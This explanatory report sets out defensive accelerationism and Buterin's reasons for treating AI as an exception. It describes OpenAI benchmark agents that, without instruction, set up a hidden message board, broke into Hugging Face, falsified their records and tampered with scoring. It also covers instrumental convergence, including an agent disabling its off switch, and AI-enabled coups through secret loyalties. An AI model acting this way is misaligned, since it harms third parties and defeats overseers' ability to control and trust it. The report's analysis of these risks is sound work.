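# Why defensive accelerationism treats AI as an exception: misaligned systems and concentrated human power

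## What is d/acc, and why does it treat AI as an exception?

Defensive accelerationism (d/acc) is the view that people should speed up progress on technologies that protect people and spread power, rather than on all technology alike. Vitalik Buterin, a programmer who cofounded the Ethereum blockchain, named the idea. He published it in an essay in November 2023 and has defended and revised it since.

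Supporters of d/acc are optimistic about most technology but wary of AI, for two main reasons: AI systems could escape human control, and AI could let a small group of people rule everyone else. Many people worry mostly about one of these risks. Those who fear only a loss of control can accept a single closely guarded laboratory, while those who fear only concentrated power can call for the strongest models to be released to everyone. Both policies are hard to accept for someone who takes both risks seriously.

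### A reply to Andreessen

In October 2023, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen published a "techno-optimist manifesto", which called for renewed enthusiasm about technology and for building it through markets. Andreessen also took an interest in effective accelerationism (e/acc), the view that technology, including AI, should advance as fast as possible with little steering. Guillaume Verdon promoted it online as "Beff Jezos". The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back* lists technology figures who were interested in e/acc, some of whom put "e/acc" in their online profiles.

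*My techno-optimism* (Buterin, 2023) answered the manifesto in about 10,000 words. Buterin was also thinking about OpenAI, whose board had just tried to fire its chief executive, Sam Altman. Unchained, a crypto news outlet, read the essay as a response to that fight.

He accepts much of Andreessen's case. His main evidence is a chart of life expectancy over the last century, where the two world wars, the Spanish flu and China's Great Leap Forward appear as dips, but the overall rise is much larger than any of them. From this he infers that even a decade of delay does great harm, and he cites recent cases such as the slow approval of Covid tests and malaria vaccines. He had also been polling people online about what to do with a technology too dangerous for general use. They much preferred delaying it for ten years to letting one party monopolise it, and his first reaction was to worry that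 they underestimated the harm of delay.

Unlike the accelerationists, Buterin thinks people need to steer technological progress. He argues that air pollution fell and the ozone layer began to recover because of public pressure, research money and treaties such as the Montreal Protocol, and that profit alone would not have been enough. In a 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours, a podcast that often covers AI risk, he explained the difference with a cartoon. The accelerationist sees a traveller with a bear behind him and a single road to a bright castle ahead, so only speed matters. The opponent of technology sees a dark castle ahead and the bright one behind. In Buterin's version, the bear is still behind the traveller, but the road forks, so he must also choose which way to go.

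The pollution cases are limited as precedents because the damage in each built up slowly enough for people to notice it and respond. His argument about AI concerns damage that would happen too quickly for that.

### Three reasons for treating AI differently

Buterin calls AI a new type of mind that could overtake human mental faculties, and he compares its arrival to humans surpassing monkeys or multicellular life surpassing single cells. People who dismiss worries about AI usually compare it to the printing press, the telephone and the aeroplane, which upset many lives but did not turn out as badly as pessimists predicted. Much of the case for treating AI as an exception depends on classing it as a new type of mind, which is a judgement about where a trend leads. Buterin acknowledged to 80,000 Hours that he was extrapolating and that AI had so far "absolutely been a tool".

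Buterin's first reason for treating AI as an exception is that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work, could cause human extinction. Developers do not know how to give such a system goals that will reliably work as intended in situations they did not foresee. The system may therefore be misaligned, which means it pursues goals, or uses means, that its developers and users did not intend and would not accept. A sufficiently capable misaligned system may lead to loss of control, where people can no longer correct, stop or replace the AI systems that shape their future. Buterin notes that a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic would probably leave some places intact to rebuild from, while a hostile superintelligence might leave none. He calls this argument speculative and warns against long chains of supposition, but he thinks it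 has survived enough scrutiny to deserve some worry.

Buterin next asks whether people would even want the future in which nothing goes wrong. He had asked people for a depiction, fictional or not, of a world with superintelligent AI that they would like to live in. The most common answer by far was the setting of Iain Banks's Culture novels, where humans live long and comfortable lives while AIs known as Minds run everything. Buterin objects that the humans there are pets. Worlds in which unenhanced humans stay in command, such as that of *Star Trek*, seem unstable to him because societies that let the machines decide would outcompete those that did not.

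The third reason is concentration of power, in which a company, a state or a small group gains control over other people, who can no longer check or undo it. Even harsh empires used to leave people some freedom, because their rulers could not be everywhere or watch everyone. Buterin expects AI to remove the limit on how many people rulers can watch. Power can be concentrated this way without misalignment, since an AI system that obeys its owner perfectly would serve the purpose well.

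This report focuses on extinction (with the loss of control that would lead to it) and rule by a few, because these two risks can support opposite conclusions about who should hold the most capable systems. The worry that humans will end up as pets matters mainly for what d/acc proposes to build instead.

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. A model has open weights when its developer releases its parameters, the numbers produced by training, so that anyone with the hardware can run and modify it. Kimi K3, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, is a current example. Releasing a model's weights spreads power and is very hard to undo, so it affects both the danger of concentrated human power and the danger of misaligned systems.

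Buterin's recent comments on the Kimi models show how he tries to handle that. According to iProUP's *Vitalik Buterin advierte que la IA ultra regulada podría profundizar la desigualdad*, he backed Moonshot's decision to leave high-level offensive hacking skills out of Kimi 3.1's training data. He thinks restricting what a model can be used for is much less bad than restricting who may use it.

### What the "d" stands for

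Buterin introduces the name d/acc right after the three reasons in his essay, complaining that too many plans to save the world give a small group "extreme and opaque power" and hope for the best. His recent example was OpenAI's board, where five people had made a momentous decision based on secret information and refused to explain it. He wanted a philosophy that took the risks seriously without making centralization its first solution.

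The "d" stands for defence, decentralization, democracy and differential. "Differential" comes from differential technology development, an idea from effective altruism (a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good). It means promoting technologies that favour defence and discouraging those that favour attack. This distinction rests on the offence-defence balance, which compares the resources needed to attack with those needed to protect against the attack.

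D/acc links defence to decentralization by arguing that loosely governed societies can survive where defence is easy, whereas people who are easy to attack need a strong protector, who tends to stay on as ruler. Buterin points to Switzerland and to the highland societies of Zomia in Asia, both sheltered by mountains, and contrasts them with the open Eurasian steppe. Defensive technology is meant to give everyone the kind of protection that mountains gave these societies. These are only a few favourable cases, but the mechanism is plausible.

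Most of the technologies he lists under this heading have little to do with AI. They include infrastructure that keeps working when supply chains fail, air filtering and fast open-source vaccines, secure phones and operating systems, and Community Notes, Twitter's system for showing corrections approved by users across the political spectrum. He says that d/acc would be worth pursuing even if the fears about AI proved largely unfounded, so the philosophy does not depend on the AI exception, although AI is the hardest case for it.

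In January 2025, *d/acc* (Buterin, 2025) defined the position more sharply as "decentralized and democratic differential defensive acceleration" and tested the definition by dropping one element at a time.

Without defence, d/acc becomes a decentralized form of e/acc, in which everyone builds everything. Some supporters of this view call it d/acc. Buterin grants that it may prevent a dictatorship by whichever faction its supporters most fear. But if attack stays easier than defence, he sees a constant risk of catastrophe, or of somebody posing as a protector and never stepping down. He also thinks this view has no good answer to the possibility that AI systems will disempower humans as a whole.

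Defence without decentralization means accepting central control for the sake of safety. Buterin cites a thought experiment in which everybody wears a tag that uploads encrypted video and audio for machines to interpret in real time. He objects that the risk often comes from the centre, and gives Covid as evidence: research funded by several governments may have started the pandemic, the World Health Organization took years to acknowledge that the virus is airborne, and coercive mandates produced a lasting backlash. The claim about the pandemic's origin is unproven, and he words it as a possibility. The WHO's delay is a better example because it shows an authority slowing down everyone who relied on it.

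The remaining variant keeps decentralized defence but gives up acceleration, which in practice means trying to slow technological progress or economic growth. Buterin repeats that delay is harmful, and adds that restraint is unstable without a totalitarian state to enforce it, since whoever cheats most gets ahead. He acknowledges that restraint has sometimes worked, including in nuclear non-proliferation so far.

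AI becomes an exception in practice in this last variant. The criticism Buterin found most compelling came from AI safety researchers and advocates, who told him that vaccines and secure phones are fine if strong AI is fifty years away, but beside the point if it is only three years away. In that case, they argued, somebody also has to slow down the dangerous work. Buterin admitted that his first essay had offered no specific way to do so. He replied by proposing legal liability and, if he became convinced that more was needed, a "soft pause" that would temporarily cut the world's supply of AI computing power. He had already wondered in 2023 whether an outright ban on the most advanced AI research might prove more popular than licensing it to a few developers. He starts from a strong presumption against delaying other technologies, but he is willing to set it aside for AI, provided that nobody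 gets exclusive control over the technology or the power to slow it down.

### Supporters and early readers

Others besides Buterin now use the label. In autumn 2024, a "d/acc Discovery Day" at Devcon, an Ethereum conference, brought together people working on neurotechnology and on biological, physical, cyber and information defence. That year the start-up incubator Entrepreneur First set up a programme named "def/acc", which offered founders a stipend for twelve weeks in exchange for an option to invest $250,000. Its cofounder Matt Clifford, as quoted by 80,000 Hours, explains defensive acceleration as "building better defensive technology". This definition doesn't address who controls the technology, so it might include a firm selling closed surveillance software to a single government, which would fail Buterin's test.

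Others have tried to define d/acc more precisely. *Reply to Vitalik on d/acc* (2025), by a reader who had arrived at similar views, reduces it to two questions about a technology: whether a small group can deploy it without needing a big one, and whether it serves defence or offence. A d/acc research group has begun what it calls "critical d/acc", which analyses the component terms one by one. Buterin presents d/acc as compatible with e/acc, effective altruism, libertarianism and several other creeds, so supporting it is a fairly weak sign of how much someone worries about AI.

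Buterin's position has held fairly steady. In February 2026, Coinspeaker's *Vitalik Buterin Outlines Ethereum's Strategic Role in the Future of AI Infrastructure* quoted him as still preferring "a positive direction" to "undifferentiated acceleration". A month later he distanced himself from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk and had raised around $500 million from cryptocurrency he gave it. According to CryptoPotato's *Vitalik Buterin Distances Himself From FLI’s Push on AI Safety*, he feared that large political campaigns would produce solutions "both authoritarian and fragile", and he pointed to roughly $40 million of his own recent funding for secure hardware and related systems.

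The 2023 essay was unusually well received. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Buterin for 80,000 Hours, thought it might be the only text that both Andreessen and an account called AI Notkilleveryoneism Memes had ever shared with approval. Buterin said this was because he had taken seriously both the fear that AI would kill everyone and the fear that it would create a totalitarian world government. Wiblin also offered him a more cynical explanation, that everybody liked the essay because it never said which consideration should win. Buterin answered that policy has more than one dimension, and that he could do more good by influencing what builders choose to build. That answer is reasonable for an engineer choosing a project, but much less helpful to a government that has to decide whether to restrain frontier AI now.

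Michael Nielsen, a researcher at the Astera Institute, published a searching response two days after Buterin's essay appeared. In *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism*, Nielsen (2023) liked that Buterin managed tensions between principles instead of pushing one all the way. He doubted that anyone could sort technologies cleanly into offensive and defensive, since most have both uses. He also asked who would pay for defensive work, because safety is largely a public good, and the makers of the Covid vaccines captured almost none of the value they created. Buterin's 2025 proposals for funding open-source projects partly answer that question. Nielsen's doubt about decentralization is harder to answer. Publishing a tool's code, or a model's weights, does not by itself give people control over it. Nielsen could in principle rewrite his open-source browser, but in practice he has to accept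 it as it is, because very few people have the skill or the time to rewrite one.

A day later, Nielsen added what he called his one major concern, that there may be "recipes for ruin". These are civilization-threatening technologies that are trivial to make once someone knows how, and that only ignorance can keep in check. He finds d/acc very sensible if no such recipes exist. If they do, he considers it a good start that leaves out the core long-run problem of how to avoid learning them at all. Nielsen does not claim to know whether they exist. But if they do, spreading powerful tools widely is close to the worst available policy, because only one of the many people who hold them has to try to cause a catastrophe.

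## How could misaligned AI take control away from people?

Nielsen's recipes for ruin cause a catastrophe only if someone decides to use them. Buterin's first reason for treating AI as an exception is that an AI system could cause one on its own.

Buterin compares AI with a new species because, as he told 80,000 Hours, machines keep passing the tests that people devise to show what only humans can do. He expects historians to date the start of roughly human-level AI to 2022 or 2023.

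Those tests measure ability, but a very capable system could still be a tool, so Buterin also has to explain why one would act against the people who built it. According to ForkLog, a cryptocurrency news site, his main reason is instrumental convergence, the idea that systems with very different goals would all have reason to gain resources and avoid shutdown.

### Instrumental convergence

Suppose a shipping company trains an AI agent to deliver as many parcels as possible on time. If the agent keeps running, it will deliver 90 percent of them on time. But there is a 20 percent chance that the managers switch it off first, and then no parcels arrive. Its expected on-time rate is therefore 72 percent. Disabling the off switch would raise that to 90 percent.

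The calculation behind the extra 18 points applies whether the goal is to deliver parcels, prove theorems or cure a disease. If a system succeeds with probability p when it keeps running, and people would otherwise shut it down with probability s, disabling the switch adds p × s to its chance of success. Money, computing power and passwords also help with most goals, so collecting them usually raises the chance of success too. "Goal" here just means the result that a system's behaviour works towards, so the system doesn't have to hate anyone, fear death or enjoy power.

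The sum is simple, but it takes several assumptions to get from there to a real system that takes control:

- The system plans towards results in the world. A model that answers one question and stops gains nothing from staying switched on.
- Training has not given the system a strong enough reason to leave the switch alone. If the parcel agent counted disabling the switch as a loss of more than 18 points, it would let the managers turn it off. Developers try to train this kind of restraint into their models, and much of the disagreement about AI risk is over whether it will hold in situations that the training did not cover.
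- The goal is open-ended enough for extra resources to keep helping. An agent with forty parcels to deliver has little use for a second data centre.
- The system is capable enough to carry out its plan, and nobody stops it, including other AI systems built for defence.

Instrumental convergence implies that taking control would be useful for many goals, but it does not show that any particular system will try. That depends largely on how people trained the system, and only evidence about real systems can settle it. People could also lose influence without any such attempt, by gradually handing their decisions to machines.

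### Why might loss of control mean extinction?

An AI system that took control might leave people alive, but those who expect extinction argue that it would have little reason to, because people could try to switch it off or build a rival, and they use land and energy it could use for its own goal. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, says in Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* that the most likely outcome is that everyone on the planet dies.

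Soares wrote a book on the subject with Eliezer Yudkowsky, the institute's cofounder. According to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026), the book argues that AI ability will not plateau at the human level, and that the goals developers specify in training will stop mattering once a system can rewrite itself. It adds that engineers cannot inspect a neural network's plans, because they grow such networks instead of designing them.

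Buterin worries that people might not escape a hostile superintelligence even by moving to another planet. Coinlive's *Vitalik Buterin Warns New Apex Species* quotes him as saying "Even Mars may not be safe". If he is right, a settlement on Mars would offer little protection against such an AI, even if it worked well against a war or a pandemic.

Critics object that these accounts are vague about how software would kill eight billion people. Thomas Larsen, a researcher at the AI Futures Project, suggested to Scripps News that a superintelligent system could trick a person into making and releasing a deadly virus. Soares thought a system with an automated laboratory might not need the person. Eric Xing, a machine-learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University who also has a doctorate in microbiology, replied that such work depends on getting the sequence, the temperature and the order of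 steps right, and that one mistake ruins it. He said that if it were easy, drug design would be easy too. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, objected more generally that people must be able to prove or disprove a scientific claim.

Xing's objection is convincing for AI systems that are about as good at biology as people are, but less so for superintelligence, which would by definition be far better. This illustrates Khlaaf's concern, though, because an argument is very hard to test if every practical difficulty can be overcome by assuming more intelligence. The case for extinction is weaker than the case for loss of control because it requires all the same assumptions and more. D/acc doesn't depend on the case for extinction, since a permanent loss of control would be bad enough to justify treating AI differently from vaccines or aeroplanes.

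### How likely do AI researchers think this is?

Buterin's 2023 essay cited a survey of machine-learning researchers and gave their average estimate of the chance that AI kills everyone as 5 to 10 percent. His own estimate that year was around 10 percent. In 2024 he told 80,000 Hours that it had fallen to 8 or 9 percent, mainly because AI had improved less between March 2023 and March 2024 than in the year before. This made it seem less likely to him that everything would go wrong within five years. He made this judgment more than two years before the events of July 2026, so his view may have changed.

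The survey he cited is part of a series by the research group AI Impacts. The 2023 round, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. One question was about the probability that AI causes human extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The 1,321 answers had a median of 5 percent and a mean of 16.2 percent, and the middle 90 percent of them ranged from 0 to 70 percent, according to *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026).

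AI Impacts collected answers for the next round in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. Portfolio, a Hungarian business news site, reported in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) that the median had doubled to 10 percent, while the mean had risen only to 18.3 percent. People tend to answer such questions in round numbers, so a median can jump from 5 to 10 without a large change in opinion. When AI Impacts pooled three wordings of the question, 51 percent of respondents gave a probability of at least 10 percent, and 26 percent gave at least 25 percent.

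There are several reasons not to rely heavily on these figures. AI Impacts invited 19,874 people and about a tenth replied, which left 1,580 to analyse after it removed those invited by mistake. AI Impacts thinks researchers at the leading AI companies are underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the venues the survey drew its names from. The answers also changed with the wording of the question. The median date by which respondents expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than humans was 2042, but when the question was about automating every occupation, it was 2098. Those two events sound almost the same, so the 56-year gap suggests that many respondents had no settled view.

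Kauk notes that superforecasters, who are forecasters with a good record, also disagree with domain experts, and that the two groups' estimates of this risk differ roughly tenfold. He also asked 241 language models the AI Impacts question. Their median answer was 10 percent, and their answers varied much less than the researchers' did. But 18 percent of the models' explanations referred to surveys, experts or forecasters, and he concludes that the models are probably repeating what people have written.

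Some people who have worked at the leading companies give much higher numbers. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) reports that Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, puts the risk of extinction at about 50 percent, with no time limit stated. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly gave 70 percent within three years, assuming no regulation or coordinated slowdown. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind said at least 10 percent, which he called absurdly high. Irving and Nanda gave these estimates in interviews with Palisade Research, a nonprofit that found its interviewees through its own contacts and admits that they are not representative.

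International Business Times reports that Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, called a 10 percent chance within a decade "not an unreasonable estimate" and added that nobody knows how to estimate it. His caveat applies to all of these numbers, which are good evidence that the fear is common among people who know the technology but much weaker evidence of how large the risk is.

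Surveys about "catastrophic" risk should be kept separate from these. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts judged that 18 of 24 AI risks each had more than a 10 percent chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years if policy did not change. But a $100 billion loss was enough to count as catastrophic, which is far short of extinction.

### The attack on Hugging Face

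In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, although nobody had told them to. The break-in is the best-documented case so far of AI systems acting outside their limits on a large scale.

OpenAI was measuring its models' hacking skills with a benchmark called ExploitGym. Each agent had to break into a piece of software through a specified weakness and retrieve a "flag", data that proves success. Some tasks were unintentionally impossible because the weakness did not allow a break-in. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, which were supposed to work in isolation from one another. *Deviant Machines* (2026) notes that they ran without the safeguards OpenAI uses for its products. The model mainly responsible was a research prototype that OpenAI did not intend to release, according to its *Hugging Face Incident Technical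 Report*.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 AI agents had set up an unauthorised message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on it. OpenAI gave the three outside investigators six days at the company and about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and written reasoning. Two of the investigators came from METR, a nonprofit that studies the capabilities and risks of AI systems, and one came from Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

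Within hours, agents on the board had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any of their tasks. But they had read the paper describing the benchmark and inferred that the scorer would also check whether they had used the specified weakness. OpenAI had not implemented that check, but the agents spent days trying to get round it. They organised projects to swap the target software for an easier version, falsify their own records and tamper with the scoring. Some then found working Hugging Face credentials on the internet and hoped the company's systems would contain clues about the scorer. By the afternoon of July 11, about 700 agents were taking part in the attack.

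The agents' reasoning shows that they recognised the attack as unethical and outside their assignment, yet more than 90 percent of the 533 agents already active on the board quickly joined. Some refused, and *Deviant Machines* quotes one that called the break-in "clearly unethical". About 7 percent of the transcripts contained falsified records of what an agent had done. Wijk and colleagues found only small tests of this technique, and wherever an agent explained the tampering, it was trying to fool the automated scorer rather than a human.

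Accounts of the motive differ. *Deviant Machines* reports that Hugging Face concluded the agent was looking for solutions stored on its servers. METR put more weight on curiosity about how the scorer worked. OpenAI reports that most of the agents already had the right flag and were trying to satisfy the imaginary check. METR's and OpenAI's accounts are fairly consistent with each other, and both are based on the agents' written reasoning, which Hugging Face would not have had when it first investigated.

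The investigators could not read all the material, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol for much of the analysis, although agents running that model had taken part in the evaluation. In a passage quoted by Platformer, they say they cannot rule out that it lied to them, though they noticed no case of it. The main facts are fairly certain, because Hugging Face experienced the attack and OpenAI admits that its agents carried it out, but the percentages are less certain.

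### Were the agents seeking power?

Buterin's 2024 claim that AI had so far only been a tool is harder to make after an attack in which, according to OpenAI, agents took "dangerous actions that no human directed". People who have studied the incident disagree about how close the agents came to trying to take control, which is different from acting without direction.

Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, gave the most alarming assessment, saying that the incident "feels like it's more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover" (quoted in Clark, 2026, *Import AI 471*). The takeover she has in mind would begin with the AI company. This route is plausible because a developer's systems hold the models, the logs and the tools for monitoring them, and by the end of the period she studied, the agents had administrator access to one of OpenAI's internal services. She was also struck that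 agents often helped their "peers" when it did nothing for their own tasks.

In *AI #178*, Zvi Mowshowitz reached a similar conclusion without assuming that the agents wanted power. He thinks they just want to complete tasks, even by methods they know the user did not intend and had tried to block. He considers better sandboxes and supervision worth having, but believes they will eventually fail if the underlying models stay misaligned, and that people could then lose control of the future.

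Others see a large gap between this incident and a takeover. Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* reports that the policy researcher Samuel Hammond considers the agents misbehaving but not "rogue", a term he reserves for an AI that has escaped its servers and is acting to evade human control. In Live Science's *No, OpenAI's model didn't go rogue when it hacked into HuggingFace*, the expert Hulme warns readers to separate the technical evidence from the marketing, since AI companies gain from showing both that their models are powerful and that they take the risks seriously. But he accepts that the agents had considerable autonomy and that OpenAI's security failed.

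A third explanation, which *The OpenAI models that hacked Hugging Face* attributes to Stamos and Woodward, is that the models were too obedient. The post disputes this, citing earlier experiments in which OpenAI models trained heavily for capability but not at all for safety became more likely to side with whatever graded their work, even against the wishes of the user or developer. The post acknowledges that these experiments don't prove what caused the attack. But siding with the grader fits the record better than excessive obedience does, because the agents were assigned to break into particular pieces of software in a particular way and spent most of their effort making it look as if they had.

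The agents in the attack gathered passwords, outside computing power and administrator rights, all to pass a test. This is good evidence for part of instrumental convergence, the claim that a narrow goal can lead AI systems to take resources nobody offered them. A system can therefore become dangerous without any ambition to rule.

The evidence about avoiding shutdown is much weaker. Some agents crashed or ended their own runs to collect information for the others, which does not look like self-preservation. This is still compatible with the theory, which predicts that a system will protect its goal, because hundreds of agents sharing a goal can lose a few and still pursue it. But a large share of the agents stopped early on July 12, when their runs ended, and activity against Hugging Face fell sharply. The agents had escaped their limits for days without OpenAI realising, but when the company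 noticed suspicious activity on July 19, it was able to halt the tests.

The conditions were also unusual. OpenAI, quoted in Reece (2026), says that the agents rarely gave up on tasks that seemed impossible, and that some tried riskier strategies as they reasoned for longer. CyberScoop quotes OpenAI's finding that the tendency to break into infrastructure can fall more than a hundredfold when the same kind of model runs with the instructions and software of the ordinary ChatGPT product. This counts against the idea that every deployed model is planning something similar. It is less reassuring about the most capable models, which developers have to test before release, sometimes with the safeguards off.

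Cotra's "more than 50%" is hard to defend as a measurement because nobody knows how much further there is to go. The agents had a goal that lasted as long as a benchmark, while a takeover would require a goal that outlasts any single task and the ability to keep people from intervening. To judge whether that gap is closing, it would help most to know how training produced this behaviour and whether the same agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. Wijk and colleagues had agreed with OpenAI to leave both questions out of their investigation.

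## How could AI let a few people rule everyone else?

Buterin argues that power could become concentrated if AI systems do exactly what their owners want and the owners no longer need anyone else's help. The agents that attacked Hugging Face, by contrast, did things nobody had told them to do.

### Why rulers have needed other people

Nobody can rule a country alone. A ruler needs people to watch the population, keep records, collect taxes and carry guns. If these people disagree with an order, they can refuse it, warn its target, leak it to a journalist or quit. The ruler therefore has to keep many of them loyal, and cannot give orders that too many of them would disobey.

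Buterin credits people in this position with preventing nuclear wars, allowing the Berlin Wall to open and saving lives during the Holocaust. He also quotes 0xAlpha, a pseudonymous writer on AI and cryptocurrency, who points out that leaders have always had to give their people some reason to fight, however flimsy. Even Hitler had to spend years talking Germans into a war. With an army of robots, Buterin writes, a dictator could get drunk at ten in the evening, get angry about insults on Twitter at eleven and send an invasion fleet across a border by midnight.

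People's ability to refuse orders has often failed to stop rulers. The Holocaust happened because a very large number of people followed orders, and those who refused saved only some of the victims. But refusal works some of the time, which limits what a ruler dares to order, and AI could remove this check altogether.

Buterin notes that in 2023 OpenAI served more than a hundred million customers with 500 employees. He fears that AI will similarly let "a 500-person political elite, or even a 5-person board" hold down an entire country. OpenAI's example is weak evidence for this, because its customers wanted its product, whereas a ruler's subjects may resist, and because the 500 employees do not include the people who made the company's chips or supplied its electricity.

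The end of OpenAI's boardroom fight supports Buterin better. The board had the legal power to fire Altman, but it lost after employees threatened to quit en masse. Buterin describes the employees as an improvised union that sided with a billionaire. They could overrule the board only because the company could not run without them. A board whose staff were AI systems would not have faced the threat of a mass resignation.

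Boaz Barak's *Mass surveillance, red lines, and a crazy weekend* (2026) shows how the same thing might happen in an ordinary government office. Barak, a computer scientist at OpenAI who was giving his own opinions, imagines AI systems staffing the Internal Revenue Service, the US tax agency. He thinks current models are arguably able, or nearly able, to do much of its work. The agency's leaders could then investigate political enemies on a large scale, and no employee would leak the names or refuse the work.

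Training AI systems to behave well might not keep them from being used to target people with audits, because each audit could look legitimate by itself. A human official can read the news and work out what the targets have in common, but an AI agent that starts each file with no memory of the others may never find out.

Barak argues that governments could use AI this way without any advances in robotics, since they already have a monopoly on violence. That is true of audits, frozen bank accounts and cancelled permits, which need little more than paperwork, but less true of arrests, because the police and soldiers who exercise that monopoly can still refuse. AI will probably replace the people who watch and administer long before it replaces the people who fight, so Buterin's drunken dictator is the possibility furthest in the future.

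AI might also make a dictatorship last longer. Human supporters lose faith, quarrel over the succession and eventually die. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that a regime could secure permanent loyalty much more easily from AI supporters, and might even store and copy itself. Buterin adds that opponents of earlier regimes could regroup somewhere remote, but AI surveillance might leave them nowhere to go. Permanent loyalty is a demanding assumption because developers would have to determine how a system will behave for decades, and OpenAI could not reliably keep its agents within a benchmark.

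### What would it cost to listen to everyone?

Surveillance takes labour, which has limited how much of it a state can do. According to Barak, one percent of East Germany's population served as informants, on top of the full-time staff of the Stasi, the secret police. The same share of a country of 80 million would be 800,000 people.

Suppose that this country uses AI instead, and that microphones already pick up and transcribe everything people say. Each person speaks 21,000 tokens a day. Tokens are the fragments of text that language models process, and 21,000 of them make roughly 16,000 words. A small, cheap model reads the transcripts for $0.07 per million tokens. These figures are assumptions, not measurements, but they show the order of magnitude:

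- Tokens per day: 80 million people × 21,000 = 1.68 trillion.
- Tokens per year: 1.68 trillion × 365 = about 613 trillion.
- Cost per year: 613 million batches of a million tokens × $0.07 = about $43 million.

That is 54 cents per person, or enough to pay each of 800,000 informants $54 a year. Human listeners could not realistically do the job. One person's daily speech takes about an hour and 47 minutes to hear at 150 words a minute, so covering the whole country would take nearly 18 million people listening for eight hours every day.

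The $43 million figure leaves out the microphones, the transcription, the storage and the people who act on the results, and these would probably cost far more. If the model cost a hundred times as much, the bill would be $4.3 billion, which a rich government could still pay.

Mistakes are a bigger problem. If the model wrongly flagged one person in a thousand each day, it would produce 80,000 false alarms, far more than a police force could investigate. But a better model that costs $7 per million tokens could reread everything those 80,000 people had said that day for about $12,000. A government that mainly wants to frighten people may not care about the remaining errors.

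The practical limits would then be getting the recordings and acting on them. Barak writes that governments sometimes get round restrictions by buying commercial data about people. He also cites Lermen and colleagues, who showed that language models can identify the people behind anonymous text on a large scale. Buterin describes governments acting on such information by letting a protest go ahead and quietly pursuing the participants afterwards.

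Barak is more hopeful about prevention. Mass surveillance requires a very large number of requests to a model, so a developer's safeguards could stop it without catching every request. He also thinks AI can help people monitor their government. Both points hold only if someone other than the ruler can run the safeguards or see the records.

### Governments, companies and conspirators

A government, a company and a group of conspirators would each start from a different position. A government that uses AI against its own citizens already has police, courts and tax records, so it mainly has to remove the people and laws that restrain it.

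*AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a paper on AI systems that companies use internally, warns that a leading developer could gain abilities usually reserved for states, such as advanced cyberweapons and intelligence analysis, without the democratic checks that states have. The developer could also gain power without planning to, if a government came to depend on its systems for critical operations. Besides overcharging its customers, as an ordinary monopoly does, it could then decide what the government is able to do.

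Conspirators inside a government or a company could try to seize power outright. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought, is a detailed study of how they might do it. Coups are normally difficult because the plotters need many soldiers and officials to go along with them. The paper identifies three ways in which AI could remove that need:

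- A leader replaces people with AI systems that are loyal to him alone. Military robots that always obey the head of state would also obey an illegal order.
- Somebody builds a secret loyalty into a system during its development. The system passes its tests, and the army or the government adopts it without knowing whom it serves. If developers use it to help build later systems, it could pass the loyalty on.
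- A few people have exclusive access to far more capable AI than anyone else. The head of an AI project might set huge numbers of copies to work on hacking, strategy and weapons before outsiders knew what the systems could do.

In *Tom Davidson on how AI-enabled coups could allow a tiny group* (Wiblin, 2025), Davidson also described how a takeover might happen. Plotters could subvert an existing army, or a private group could build its own armed forces. An elected leader could also use AI to dismantle the checks on their office.

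Building a private army looks the hardest of these, because weapons and factories are difficult to hide and a state that noticed them could step in early. An elected leader has the easiest start because he already commands the police and the army. He can automate one office at a time in the name of efficiency, so there might be no single day when the public could say a coup had happened.

Nobody has carried out an AI-enabled coup, so the case for taking such coups seriously depends on whether the mechanisms are plausible. Even secret loyalties, which may look like the least plausible mechanism, could go undetected. OpenAI took days to notice that hundreds of its agents were attacking another company, and a loyalty that an expert had hidden would probably be harder to find.

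Forethought's proposed defences include training AI systems to refuse to help with coups, auditing them for hidden loyalties and giving several parties access to the most powerful capabilities. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* notes that surveillance could also help by exposing people who are plotting a coup. Surveillance would be little use against a coup by the people who run it.

### "Balance of Power" and forced diffusion

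Buterin places AI within a more general theory in his December 2025 essay *Balance of Power*. He argues that people fear big business, big government and mobs, but also want the progress that these forces can bring. The trouble is that a large organisation's lead over smaller rivals can keep growing, which happens if having twice the resources produces more than twice the progress.

Buterin says two things historically kept that gap from growing without limit. Large organisations wasted a lot of effort coordinating their own members, and their knowledge spread to everyone else as employees changed jobs and competitors took products apart to see how they worked.

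Automation reduces waste in large organisations because they have fewer people to coordinate. Proprietary software slows the spread of knowledge because a company can let customers use a product without letting them inspect or change it. A closed AI model is an extreme example, since millions of people can use it through a website without receiving a copy.

Buterin proposes forcing technology to spread, as it used to do by itself. He points to rules that already have this effect, such as the European Union's requirement that devices share a common charging port, and bans on contracts that stop employees from joining a competitor. He also suggests a tax that would be higher for more proprietary products and zero for those whose makers share the technology. If companies still refuse to cooperate, he wants people to build tools that work with the companies' products without permission, such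 as alternative apps for a social network.

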